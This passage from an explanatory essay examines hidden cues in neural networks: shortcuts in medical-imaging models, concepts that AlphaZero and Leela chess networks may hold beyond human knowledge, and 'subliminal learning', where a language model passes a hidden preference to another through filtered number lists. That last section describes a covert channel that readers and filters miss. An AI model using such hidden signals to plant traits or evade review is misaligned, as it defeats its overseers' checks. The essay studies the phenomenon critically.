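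Hill and colleagues then tried to remove the cues that came from differences between sites or manufacturers, but the networks still found other patterns, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an announcement from Dartmouth Health, the hospital group where the researchers work, calls these attempts only marginally successful. Hill explained there that a network prevented from learning one cue will learn another that it had previously ignored.

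The researchers also acknowledge that a network that can learn to recognise the year or the machine doesn't necessarily use that information when it predicts something else. They call the predictions shortcuts mainly because knees can't plausibly show what someone eats. That is a good argument about predicting whether someone eats beans, but it is risky as a general rule. The same reasoning would have led ophthalmologists to dismiss the prediction of sex from retinas, which turned out to rely partly on anatomy.

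### Pneumonia and COVID-19

Diagnostic networks have had the same problem. In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals, and it did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the network had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for example from a metal token that staff place in the picture. It could then use how common pneumonia was at each hospital to make reasonable predictions without learning much about pneumonia.

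DeGrave and colleagues examined networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays in their 2021 paper, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. According to *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, they showed that strong results could come from confounding factors, which happen to vary along with the disease, instead of from the disease itself.

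### Testing at a new site

The most natural test is to try a model on images from a new hospital, because many things change at once and nobody has to name the cue in advance. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks on PadChest, a collection of chest X-rays from Spain. The networks detected fluid around the lungs with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.93 on held-back images from the same collection, but the network trained on full images had an AUC of 0.72 on American X-rays.

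A drop like this is a warning, but it doesn't prove that the network used a shortcut. The new hospital may have sicker patients, different machines or different rules for labelling images. In the retina studies, accuracy at predicting sex fell at a second hospital, and eye disease seemed to explain most of the drop.

Success at a new hospital is also ambiguous. It shows that whatever the network uses is present at both hospitals and is related to the disease in a similar way, but the network may still be using a shortcut. If both hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed, for example, a network can do well at both by recognising bedside X-rays.

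### Covering the part that should matter

Researchers can also cover the part of the image where the disease should be. If the network still detects the disease, it must be using something else. Sourget and colleagues blacked out a rectangle around the lungs and trained new networks on what remained. The new networks still detected pneumonia with an AUC of at least 0.74. A radiology resident who looked at images with the lungs removed found two of the 35 conditions present.

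This is strong evidence that the rest of the image contains usable clues, but some of them may be medically valid. A mask that follows the outline of the lungs leaves the heart visible, and fluid around the lungs can extend past the mask. The mask's outline can also reveal the shape of what it hides, so the researchers also used rectangular masks.

Their glaucoma networks seemed to pass. Doctors diagnose this eye disease partly from the optic disc, especially from how much of it is taken up by the cup, its central hollow. The networks had an AUC of 0.68 on full photographs of the retina and 0.78 on the disc alone. With the disc hidden, the AUC was 0.58, or 0.44 if the mask was a rectangle. These results are roughly what one would hope for from networks that had learned to use the disc.

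The researchers then changed the size of the mask in only one group, either the healthy eyes or the eyes with glaucoma. The smallest increase raised the AUC of the network trained on discs alone to 1.0, which means it separated the groups perfectly. The network was apparently responding to the size of the visible area. Disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma, and it varies between populations, so a network that relies on it could do worse for some groups of patients.

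The experiment shows that a network can use the right region for the wrong reason. The earlier AUCs didn't reveal this, and a saliency map that highlighted the disc would have looked reassuring. The experiment doesn't show how much the network relies on natural differences in disc size, because enlarging the mask reveals more of the retina without enlarging the disc. Sourget and colleagues add that their saliency method may miss cues such as scanner noise.

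### Matching patients on the suspected cause

Researchers who suspect a particular cue can choose test patients so that it no longer predicts the disease. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley et al., 2019) used this method on a network that detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78 on ordinary test images. The AUC fell to 0.67 when the patients were balanced on traits such as age and sex, and to 0.52, about the same as guessing, when they were also balanced on hospital variables such as the scanner model.

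A simpler check is to predict the disease from the suspected shortcuts alone, without the image. Sourget and colleagues did this using each patient's year of birth and sex, and the direction of the X-ray beam. These predicted an enlarged heart with an AUC of 0.77 and a collapsed lung with an AUC of 0.70. If an image network scores no higher, its score is not evidence that it detects disease.

Matching covers only recorded variables, and it can also remove too much. If doctors mark an X-ray as urgent because the leg is visibly deformed, balancing the patients on urgency will remove some of the difference between broken and unbroken hips. The AUC could then fall because the test has become harder, even if the network was looking at the bone.

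### Changing one thing in the image

The most direct experiment is to alter one feature in an image, keep everything else the same and see how the network's output changes. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that adds a disease to a real chest X-ray from a written request. Radiologists judged 93% of the altered images realistic. For the six diseases kept in the study, the tool added the requested one in 89% to 99% of cases.

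Cooke and colleagues added one disease at a time to healthy X-rays and ran four existing networks on the edited images. The networks' scores also rose for diseases that hadn't been added. In one network, ElixrB, scores for pneumonia and for fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+ was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for every other disease. The networks seem to have learned, in part, that sick patients tend to have several diseases at once.

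Training on X-rays from many hospitals did not prevent this. Of two networks from the same family, the one trained on several collections of X-rays showed more of the effect than the one trained on a single collection. Diseases occur together everywhere, so adding hospitals doesn't remove the correlation between them.

However, the tool often enlarged the heart without being asked to. This happened in 35% to 50% of cases for most diseases, and in 92% when it was asked to add fluid to the lungs. A network that reports an enlarged heart in these images is correct. But the enlargement can't easily explain why adding fluid also raised the score for a hernia.

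Cooke and colleagues then trained a new network on both real and altered X-rays. It relied less on unrelated diseases, and its AUCs improved on most diseases at outside hospitals. But it also learned a new, milder shortcut. It tended to underrate one disease when another was present, because the tool that altered the X-rays had added only one disease at a time.

Hidden features are harder to test this way, because people can only request changes they can describe and radiologists can only check changes they can see. An image generator might alter a faint pattern along with the disease it was asked to change, and neither the radiologists nor the researchers would know which of the two the network had responded to.

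### Looking for unwanted information inside the network

Probes test whether a network's activations contain information that it shouldn't need, such as the patient's sex or the hospital. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, combined more than 20 such methods in one program. They look for cases where

I(E; A | Y) > 0

E stands for the activations, A for the suspected attribute (the patient's sex), and Y for the correct diagnosis. The expression measures how much information the activations contain about the attribute among patients with the same diagnosis. If it is zero, the activations contain no information about the patient's sex beyond what the diagnosis provides.

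The researchers first tried the methods on artificial data, where they knew the answer. Three of the 13 methods falsely detected a shortcut every time in data that contained only noise. Requiring agreement among at least seven of twelve methods removed the false alarms. With the three unreliable methods excluded, three to five of the remaining ten detected sex in one collection of real chest X-rays, and two or three did in another. This agreement is modest. The methods also gave identical patterns of results for age and race, which suggests that they are too coarse to distinguish the two.

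Even a reliable positive result from a probe doesn't show that the network uses the attribute for diagnosis. Probes are more useful for deciding which cue to test next by matching patients or altering images. A probe also needs labels for the attribute, so someone must have thought of the attribute and recorded it.

### Cues that nobody suspects

All of these tests depend on someone's guess. Matching, editing and probing work only if someone has already named the suspected cue. Masking requires knowing which part of the image should matter, and doctors knew this for pneumonia but not for predicting sex from the retina. Testing at a new hospital requires the least guesswork, but it exposes a cue only if the cue works differently there. Anyone who looks at the star and moon pictures can think of moving the shapes, but people may never think of a faint pattern from a machine's software. Even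 if they do, Hill's experience suggests that another cue may take its place.

Some shortcuts will also work at every new hospital where a network is tested. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and earlier researchers found that networks use the tubes to detect the condition. Suppose that at every hospital 80% of patients with a collapsed lung have a tube, and 1% of other patients do. A network that detects only tubes will have an AUC of about 0.90 at every hospital. Its AUC will be 0.5 among patients without tubes, whose collapsed lungs doctors may not have found yet. The link between tube and disease is stable and has a medical reason, but it comes from the treatment, so it doesn't help doctors decide whom to treat.

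To find this shortcut, researchers would have to test the model separately on patients without tubes, which they can do because a tube is easy to see. If treatment left an equally reliable but invisible trace, the results from every hospital would look like evidence that the model had found a real signal.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they study the causes of disease. Researchers who link coffee to heart attacks may overlook that coffee drinkers smoke more, but they at least know that they measured coffee. When a network uses a hidden feature, researchers know neither what the network measured nor what else varies with it. This is a strong reason to turn the feature into something measurable first, as Delavari and colleagues did with blood vessels in the retina. Doctors can then check how the number of vessel branches varies with age, camera and disease, without using the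 network.

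## Does a superhuman chess program have concepts that grandmasters lack?

Some problems with medical scans don't arise in chess. A chess position contains no traces of a scanner or hospital, and a program that relies on a false pattern will lose games. Researchers can also compare what a program has learned with centuries of written chess knowledge. Much of this research concerns AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person.

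AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move, along with an estimate of who will win. A search program then uses the network to explore sequences of moves and picks one to play. When AlphaZero plays a move that no grandmaster would consider, the network may have learned something that people don't know, or the search may have looked further ahead than a person can.

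### Human concepts in a self-taught program

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, started with concepts that people have. They trained probes on the network's activations for up to 100,000 positions from recorded human games. Some probes predicted scores from Stockfish, such as how safe the king is. Stockfish is a leading chess program, and its older versions calculate these scores with formulas written by people. Other probes predicted simpler facts, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

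Many of the probes were accurate, although AlphaZero had never trained on a human game. Most did badly on the untrained network, so the information must have become readable during training. When McGrath and colleagues predicted the network's evaluations from the piece counts alone, the weights also settled close to the piece values that beginners learn.

The later layers were harder to explain. For most concepts, the probes stopped improving about halfway through the network. The remaining layers might be selecting a move or computing features that weren't on the researchers' list. When McGrath and colleagues split the activations into recurring patterns without human labels, they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

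Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues found something similar in another network that plays at grandmaster level (*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, 2025). Early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but deeper layers did so with only 50% to 65%. Lomasov and colleagues call the deeper representations "alien". The accuracy figures don't establish this, because a late layer may have dropped information that the network no longer needs, or may store it in a form that a probe can't detect.

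*Chessformer* (2026) describes the features of Maia-3, a network from a family trained to predict human moves, as "highly interpretable". We would expect this of a network that imitates people, so it is little evidence about a network that learned without human examples.

### Finding a concept without naming it

A probe for a known concept can only find what people and the program share. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the journal version of their 2023 preprint, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that only the program has. They call the machine's knowledge M and human knowledge H. The value of a queen is in the overlap, M ∩ H, while the concepts they looked for are in M − H.

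Their method assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations. It looks for directions that could explain why the search chose one line of play over another:

1. Pick a position in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, prefer different moves. The difference is likely to reflect something learned late in training.
2. Run the search and keep the line it chose, along with worse lines that it considered. Some of these begin with a different first move, and others leave the chosen line a few moves later.
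3. Record the network's activations at each position along these lines.
4. Find the sparsest vector v, meaning one with as few non-zero numbers as possible, that scores the chosen line above the rejected ones.

Step 4 amounts to the following problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the chosen and rejected lines, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in v. Suppose a layer had only three units, with activations of 2, 5 and 1 in the chosen line and 3, 1 and 1 in the rejected one. The vector (0, 1, 0) would satisfy the inequality because it scores the lines 5 and 1. A vector of zeros would also satisfy it, so in practice the search must require a minimum gap between the two scores. If a plan is meant to prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

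The main layer that Schut and colleagues studied has 16,384 units, so it is easy to find a vector that fits the lines from one position. Many such vectors will mean nothing in other positions, and others will represent ideas that every chess player knows. Schut and colleagues therefore used two filters.

### Teachable and new

The first filter tests whether another network can learn the concept. For each vector, Schut and colleagues collected other positions, which they call prototypes, where the vector also scored AlphaZero's chosen line above a worse one. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student, choosing one that picked the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on the others.

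As a control, the researchers trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students that learned from prototypes improved more. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play.

This control helps to rule out the possibility that the vector merely tracks how well a player is doing. Such a vector would also score the chosen line above the rejected ones, but almost any position would then count as a prototype, and teaching with prototypes should work no better than teaching with random positions. However, the students taught with prototypes also improved more on random positions, so the prototypes may have been better training material in general.

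The first filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. Schut and colleagues link this figure to the rule that the student must rarely agree with AlphaZero at the start, so a rejected concept may still be learnable.

The second filter is meant to test for novelty. Schut and colleagues took the main directions in the network's activations on human games, and the same number from AlphaZero's own games. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from each set, and kept the vector only if the directions from AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error no matter how many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Out of every 1,000 original candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 both.

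The filter compares games, so it can miss knowledge that grandmasters have but rarely use. For example, they may understand a plan but avoid it because it is too risky with little time on the clock. The filter also uses AlphaZero's network to represent both sets of games, so it can't detect how people think about a position.

Schut and colleagues chose which layers to search by comparing the ranks of the layers' activations for AlphaZero's games and for human games. The rank is the number of independent directions the activations cover. In layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body, it was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5%. The input positions had nearly equal ranks, 728 and 730, so the difference doesn't seem to come simply from more varied inputs.

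This is only suggestive evidence that the machine has concepts people lack. Rank counts every independent direction, even if it is faint or meaningless. AlphaZero also trained on its own games, so its network may draw finer distinctions among the kinds of positions that arise in those games.

### What four grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues then tested the concepts on four of the world's top grandmasters. Each grandmaster first looked for the best move in puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally worked on four new puzzles for each concept. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

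| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying | Extra puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |

The last score, 7 of 16, is calculated from other reported figures. The journal gives it as 7 of 15, but the gain of 6 percentage points reported there and the 44% that Schut and colleagues reported in the 2023 preprint both fit 7 of 16.

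All four grandmasters improved, but one improved by only a single puzzle. Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 52, and nearly half of the gain came from one person. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. The published counts seem inconsistent with such a small error. If eight changes are positive, three are zero, two are negative and the total is 11 puzzles, the standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still unlikely to be pure luck but is much weaker evidence than seven standard errors would be.

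### A bishop that moves twice

In one puzzle, White has to decide where to put a bishop. The grandmaster chose e3, a natural move that develops a piece and helps to control the centre. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, to g5, where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3.

The position is now the same as if the bishop had gone straight to e3, except that Black has had a free pawn move, to h6. A free move is normally an advantage, but this one weakens the squares around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. In return White gets a better position for the rest of the game, though no immediate checkmate. White stands better after the sacrifice with Black's pawn on h6, but would be lost if the pawn were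 still on its original square.

Each part of this plan is familiar, since players often provoke pawn moves to create weaknesses and know that a queen sacrifice can work. The plan seems new in combining these ideas and in giving up the queen for a long-term advantage. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster called that plan "not natural", but improved from none of four puzzles to two of four on this concept after studying the solutions.

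Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two positions have in common. To find out, they linked the vector to vectors for known concepts, and found connections to controlling space and to recapturing pieces. These links fit the puzzles, but they don't define the concept well enough for someone to recognise it in a new position.

The grandmasters did not learn every concept. The 2023 preprint describes one concept that involves valuing space above material (the pieces and pawns on the board). The grandmaster found AlphaZero's pawn move to g4 in one position but missed its pawn move to a4, on the other side of the board, in another. Schut and colleagues suggest that overthinking may have hurt some results. Four puzzles per concept are too few to show whether a grandmaster failed to learn the concept or one puzzle was unusually hard.

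### Other reasons for the improvement

Unlike the student networks, the grandmasters had no control group for comparison. A control group of other grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions before taking the same final test. Without one, the improvement could come from practice, or from a general lesson such as "look for a quiet move that seems wrong". Schut and colleagues accept that this kind of priming may explain part of the gain, although they argue that top players already look for unusual moves. Chance differences in difficulty between the two sets of puzzles may also have contributed.

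The scoring also counts only AlphaZero's move as correct, so a grandmaster might lose a point for an equally good move. In other positions, AlphaZero's move may well be the only right answer. In one example, most players would continue attacking Black's king with a rook, but only AlphaZero's plan, which starts by withdrawing the queen, keeps White's advantage.

AlphaZero's choice of moves can also depend on the training run. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times and compared its responses to a popular opening, the Ruy Lopez. Two of the networks gave about 90% probability to one reply, and the other two gave nearly as much to a different reply. Many experts consider the two moves equally good. A grandmaster who learns to predict one version of AlphaZero may therefore be learning choices specific to that version along with general truths about chess.

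The filters kept only concepts that a neural network had already learned from examples, so the grandmasters' success on eight out of 13 is not an estimate of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. It is even less informative about whether some of that knowledge is alien, in the sense that no explanation could convey it. The study provides reasonable evidence that AlphaZero uses some plans that top players overlook and can begin to pick up from examples. It is much less clear that each vector corresponds to a single concept.

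### Concept or calculation?

Calculating further might be the only reason AlphaZero found the bishop move that a grandmaster missed. In that case the program would have more computing power than people, but not necessarily a concept that they lack. The third-phase results are some evidence against this explanation. Studying a dozen or so solutions can't make a grandmaster calculate much further, so if the gains are real, the grandmasters must have learned something about which moves to consider.

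In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found evidence that a chess program's neural network does some calculation itself, as well as supplying learned knowledge to the search. They studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design, with the search switched off. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. In one, White sacrifices a knight, a pawn takes it and White's rook gives checkmate. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the rook's move before the knight has moved.

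Leela's network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues slightly changed each puzzle, for example by removing a piece, so that the best move was different. They then copied the activations for one square from the changed puzzle into the network as it processed the original. Copying the activations for the square where White's second move would land (the rook's square in the example) lowered the probability of the right move by an unusually large amount, equivalent on average to a drop from 50% to 13%. Excluding the square changed in the puzzle and the square where the first move lands, the most influential other square produced a drop equivalent to 50% to about 37%.

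A probe could also predict the player's second move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, blocking a single connection between the squares of the second and first moves reduced the chance of the right move by an amount equivalent to a drop from 50% to 18%.

These puzzles were unusually hard, and Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play in each. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to longer and branching lines. The network held some information about the seventh move, counting both players' moves, although the probe's accuracy was low. The network also evaluated alternative lines. When a position had two good lines and Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one, the network often switched to the other. How far it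 looked ahead depended heavily on the type of position.

A direction in a chess network's activations could therefore represent the result of a short calculation, such as "the rook will reach this square", rather than a strategic idea. McGrath and colleagues saw hints of look-ahead in AlphaZero's network too. Schut and colleagues did not test whether their vectors carry this kind of information. But their teaching test makes it less likely that the surviving vectors represent only one-off calculations, because those would not apply to many different positions.

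Learned preferences and calculation can also conflict. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activations at each layer of the Leela network into a choice of move. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer gave the right move but the final output was wrong. Most of these solutions involved a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quiet move. The look-ahead was working normally, but the late layers increasingly favoured safe play. When the researchers pushed the activations away from safety, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

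Any chess player would recognise the network's preference for safety over aggression. It probably helps in most games, but it made the network miss some immediate checkmates. A superhuman program's learned preferences are therefore not always worth copying, and a concept that only the machine has could mislead in the same way.

### Go players after AlphaGo

In Go, people have had longer to learn from a program, and far more of them have tried. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game was a stone on the fifth line from the edge, though players learn from childhood to play this kind of move only on the third or fourth line. AlphaGo's team estimated the chance of a person playing it at one in 10,000. Schut and colleagues use the move as their main example of knowledge that only machines have.

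*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, on a later version, AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. Silver says that during 40 days of training it rediscovered the standard sequences that people play in the corners of the board, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. He says professionals now study the new sequences and use them in top competitions. The paper also cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues to support the claim that AlphaGo's Move 37 opened up new strategies for human players.

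So a move that looked like a mistake in 2016 is now part of human Go. This is better evidence that experts can adopt a program's ideas than a test of four people is, although Silver helped to build the program and so is not a neutral source. It is weaker evidence that they learn concepts, because a player can memorise a corner sequence and win with it without knowing why it works. To show that players had learned a concept, researchers would need to test them in positions where the memorised moves no longer apply.

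### Explaining moves in words

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, gave language models a similar test. They took 100 positions from master games. In each position, Stockfish's best move keeps a modest advantage and another move loses it. Each model saw four positions that could follow from the good move and four that could follow from the weaker one. It then had to propose a rule, such as "White has an advanced pawn", that was true only of the positions following the good move. Because Stockfish supplied the continuations, the models didn't have to calculate them.

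Press and Golubev tested the rules on 24 new positions. Eight followed from the good move, eight followed from the weaker one, and eight began with the good move but lost the advantage later. A rule's score was its lowest accuracy on any of the three groups, so it couldn't score well by relying on an irrelevant difference between the first two. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 3.1%, and the best of the eight models averaged 17.3%. Many rules just described the board, such as one from Fable 5 that checked whether the queens were on two particular squares.

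The models did better when they first built a set of general rules. Press and Golubev had each model propose 100 rules, kept those that were more common in winning than in losing positions, and used the ones that best fitted each move. Fable 5's score rose to 29.6%, the highest of any model. Most of the rules used familiar ideas, such as being ahead in material, but a few were unusual. One compares the share of each player's legal moves that risk losing the moved piece. Chess players may have no name for this, but they would easily understand it.

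Even 29.6% is low, but that doesn't show that the rest of Stockfish's advantage depends on unnamed concepts. Some good moves may work only because of the exact arrangement of the pieces, with no general idea to explain them. The models may also have chosen badly among the rules they had. When Press and Golubev used the test answers to pick the best rule from all eight models for each position, the score was 66.0%. Hindsight inflates this score, but the result suggests that ordinary concepts can explain more than any one model did.

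Fifteen titled players compared explanations produced with and without the stock of rules. They preferred those produced with it 59.9% of the time, though the margin of error includes 50%. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) also found language promising for conveying a program's strategy to people, but found limits to descriptions made only of concepts.

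Stockfish's reasons for a move might still differ from the explanation, and Press and Golubev say that they did not test this. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connect a small language model to the layers of Leela's network, so that its explanations can draw on the engine's own computation. The combined system, QUEEN, plays at about the level of a typical grandmaster and explains its moves in fluent prose. Bhaskar and colleagues judged the explanations by the quality of the recommended moves, the system's success at solving puzzles and another language model's ratings of the text's coherence. None of these measures tests whether the prose describes what Leela's network computed. QUEEN also learned its style of explanation from examples written by GPT-5.6 Sol, an ordinary language model, so if Leela has a concept that people have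 never named, QUEEN had no examples of how to express it.

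## Do language models use signals in text that people cannot read?

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits and symbols. It can respond to patterns in these tokens that no writer intended, even in text written for people to read. The clearest example involves model-written text that contains no words.

### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a preference to another through lists of numbers, an effect they named subliminal learning. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2026, and several other groups have repeated the experiment. It has five steps:

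1. Give a model (the teacher) an instruction such as "You love cats."
2. Ask it to continue short lists of random numbers.
3. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Train another copy of the original model (the student) on the remaining lists, without the instruction.
5. Ask the student what its favourite animal is.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, did this with 10,000 lists per dataset and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. In their best run with the model's default prompt, the share of answers mentioning a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. But the effect depended heavily on the prompt. The default prompt identifies the model as Qwen, and without that line during questioning, the share was only 12.9%. When the prompt identified the model as ChatGPT in both training and questioning, the share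 reached 97.9%.

Nief and colleagues attributed the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and adding a small correction to each weight matrix. The rank of the correction is the number of independent directions in which it can change the matrix. In their runs, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

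Two later studies contradict them. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the size of the training steps separately for each rank and found that the effect weakened steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 lists, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Full training could also pass on a preference, but it needed far more lists. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also found the effect under full training, in a small model. The effect therefore doesn't require LoRA, but its size depends heavily on how researchers train the student.

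Training on any numbers might change a model's favourite animal, so Tang and colleagues also trained matching control student models on lists from the same model without the preference. They measured the effect as the difference between the two groups.

Nobody has found the preferred animal by looking at the lists. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues asked other language models to judge the lists, and also showed the lists to a model in its prompt instead of training it on them. Neither method revealed the preference. The preference is easier to detect in the trained student. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) could identify the trait of nearly every student from its weights. When they used a student to interpret requests for an image generator, the generator drew the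 student's preferred animal more often.

### Why the starting model matters

The effect is usually strongest when the teacher and student are copies of the same model. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why, and a simple version takes a few lines.

Suppose both models start with the same weights, and training then moves the teacher's weights by a small amount d. For a given input, let J be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

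s = η Jᵀ J d

where η is a small positive number. The overlap between the two movements is

d · s = η ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's. If the teacher's training step strengthened a preference for cats, the student's step will also strengthen it, or at least not weaken it, whatever the input is about.

For example, suppose the output for some list is 2a + b, where a and b are weights, and learning to prefer cats raised the teacher's a by 0.3. The teacher's output is then 0.6 higher than the student's. Training the student to match it raises both of the student's weights, and raises a more than it raises b. In a network with a different history, the output for the same list might be b − 2a, so training it towards a higher output would lower a.

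*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only the student's first step and doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned with the teacher's change. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to many steps and tests it on a network that recognises handwritten digits. Besides one output for each digit, the network has extra outputs that play no part in the teacher's training. The student is trained only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it can then recognise real digits much better than chance. In these experiments, the student had to start with the same weights as the teacher.

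The requirement is looser in language models. Tang and colleagues tried many training settings for pairs of small models and counted the runs in which the student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
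| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Some transfer occurs even between models of different designs, but it is much weaker. For the OLMo models, sharing only the random starting weights gave no clear advantage. Starting from the same fully trained language model mattered most. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came from long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

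### A signal that depends on the network

The theorem doesn't directly cover a teacher that has only received an instruction, because its weights haven't changed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for this case. An instruction to love cats mostly shifts the teacher's activations in one direction. The shift makes the teacher talk about cats in ordinary conversation and slightly changes which numbers it produces when writing a list of them. The student learns a similar shift because it helps predict those numbers, and this then affects the student's conversation too.

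The evidence for this is good. When Blank and colleagues removed the direction from the teacher's activations while the teacher produced the lists, nearly all of the effect disappeared. Undoing the shift along the student's own learned direction removed over half of its preference. Students also learned random directions from their teachers, but these didn't give them recognisable traits.

An experiment by Hadley and Gultepe suggests that accidental connections inside the network carry much of the signal in the numbers. If the signal consisted of familiar associations, such as more nines because people say that cats have nine lives, random noise in the model's weights should blur them and weaken the effect. Hadley and Gultepe added noise to one copy of a model and used that copy as both teacher and student. The effect became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. They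 acknowledge that this doesn't prove that accidental connections carry all of the signal.

Part of the signal can be as simple as how often each number comes first in a list. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only those frequencies. The new lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in larger OLMo models. A person can perceive this pattern by counting, but couldn't tell from the counts alone that the teacher preferred elephants, because the link between the numbers and the animal lies mostly in the network.

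In a related experiment by Draganov and colleagues, a teacher model with a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answered ordinary questions in words. Filters removed every answer that seemed to reveal the preference, but the signal still passed between different families of models. Feng and colleagues report that later work found that language models and people could often identify the preference by reading the filtered answers. The signal that passes easily between models therefore seems to be the one that people can partly read.

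The signal in the numbers is therefore closer to an artefact than to a discovery about the world. The faint patterns in photographs helped a new network classify real cats and ships, whereas the lists of numbers contain information about the teacher but probably almost nothing about cats.

This also affects how to interpret the chess research by Schut and colleagues. In their first teaching test, the teacher and student were two versions of AlphaZero that shared most of their training history, so some of what the student learned could have been specific to that network. The grandmasters' improvement is better evidence of a real concept, because human players don't share AlphaZero's network.

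### Strings that look like noise

Other unreadable text carries a meaning that many models can use. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) shuffled the words of ordinary sentences and inserted exclamation marks. A program then repeatedly swapped tokens, keeping the changes that made two small models more likely to translate the string back into the original sentence. The resulting strings are a jumble of words, word fragments, code and punctuation.

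Duan and colleagues asked models plain English questions about these strings. One set was about invented facts, so that models couldn't answer from memory, and the other was 100 simple arithmetic problems. The table gives the share of correct answers for three models that weren't used in the search, with the shuffled sentences as a baseline.

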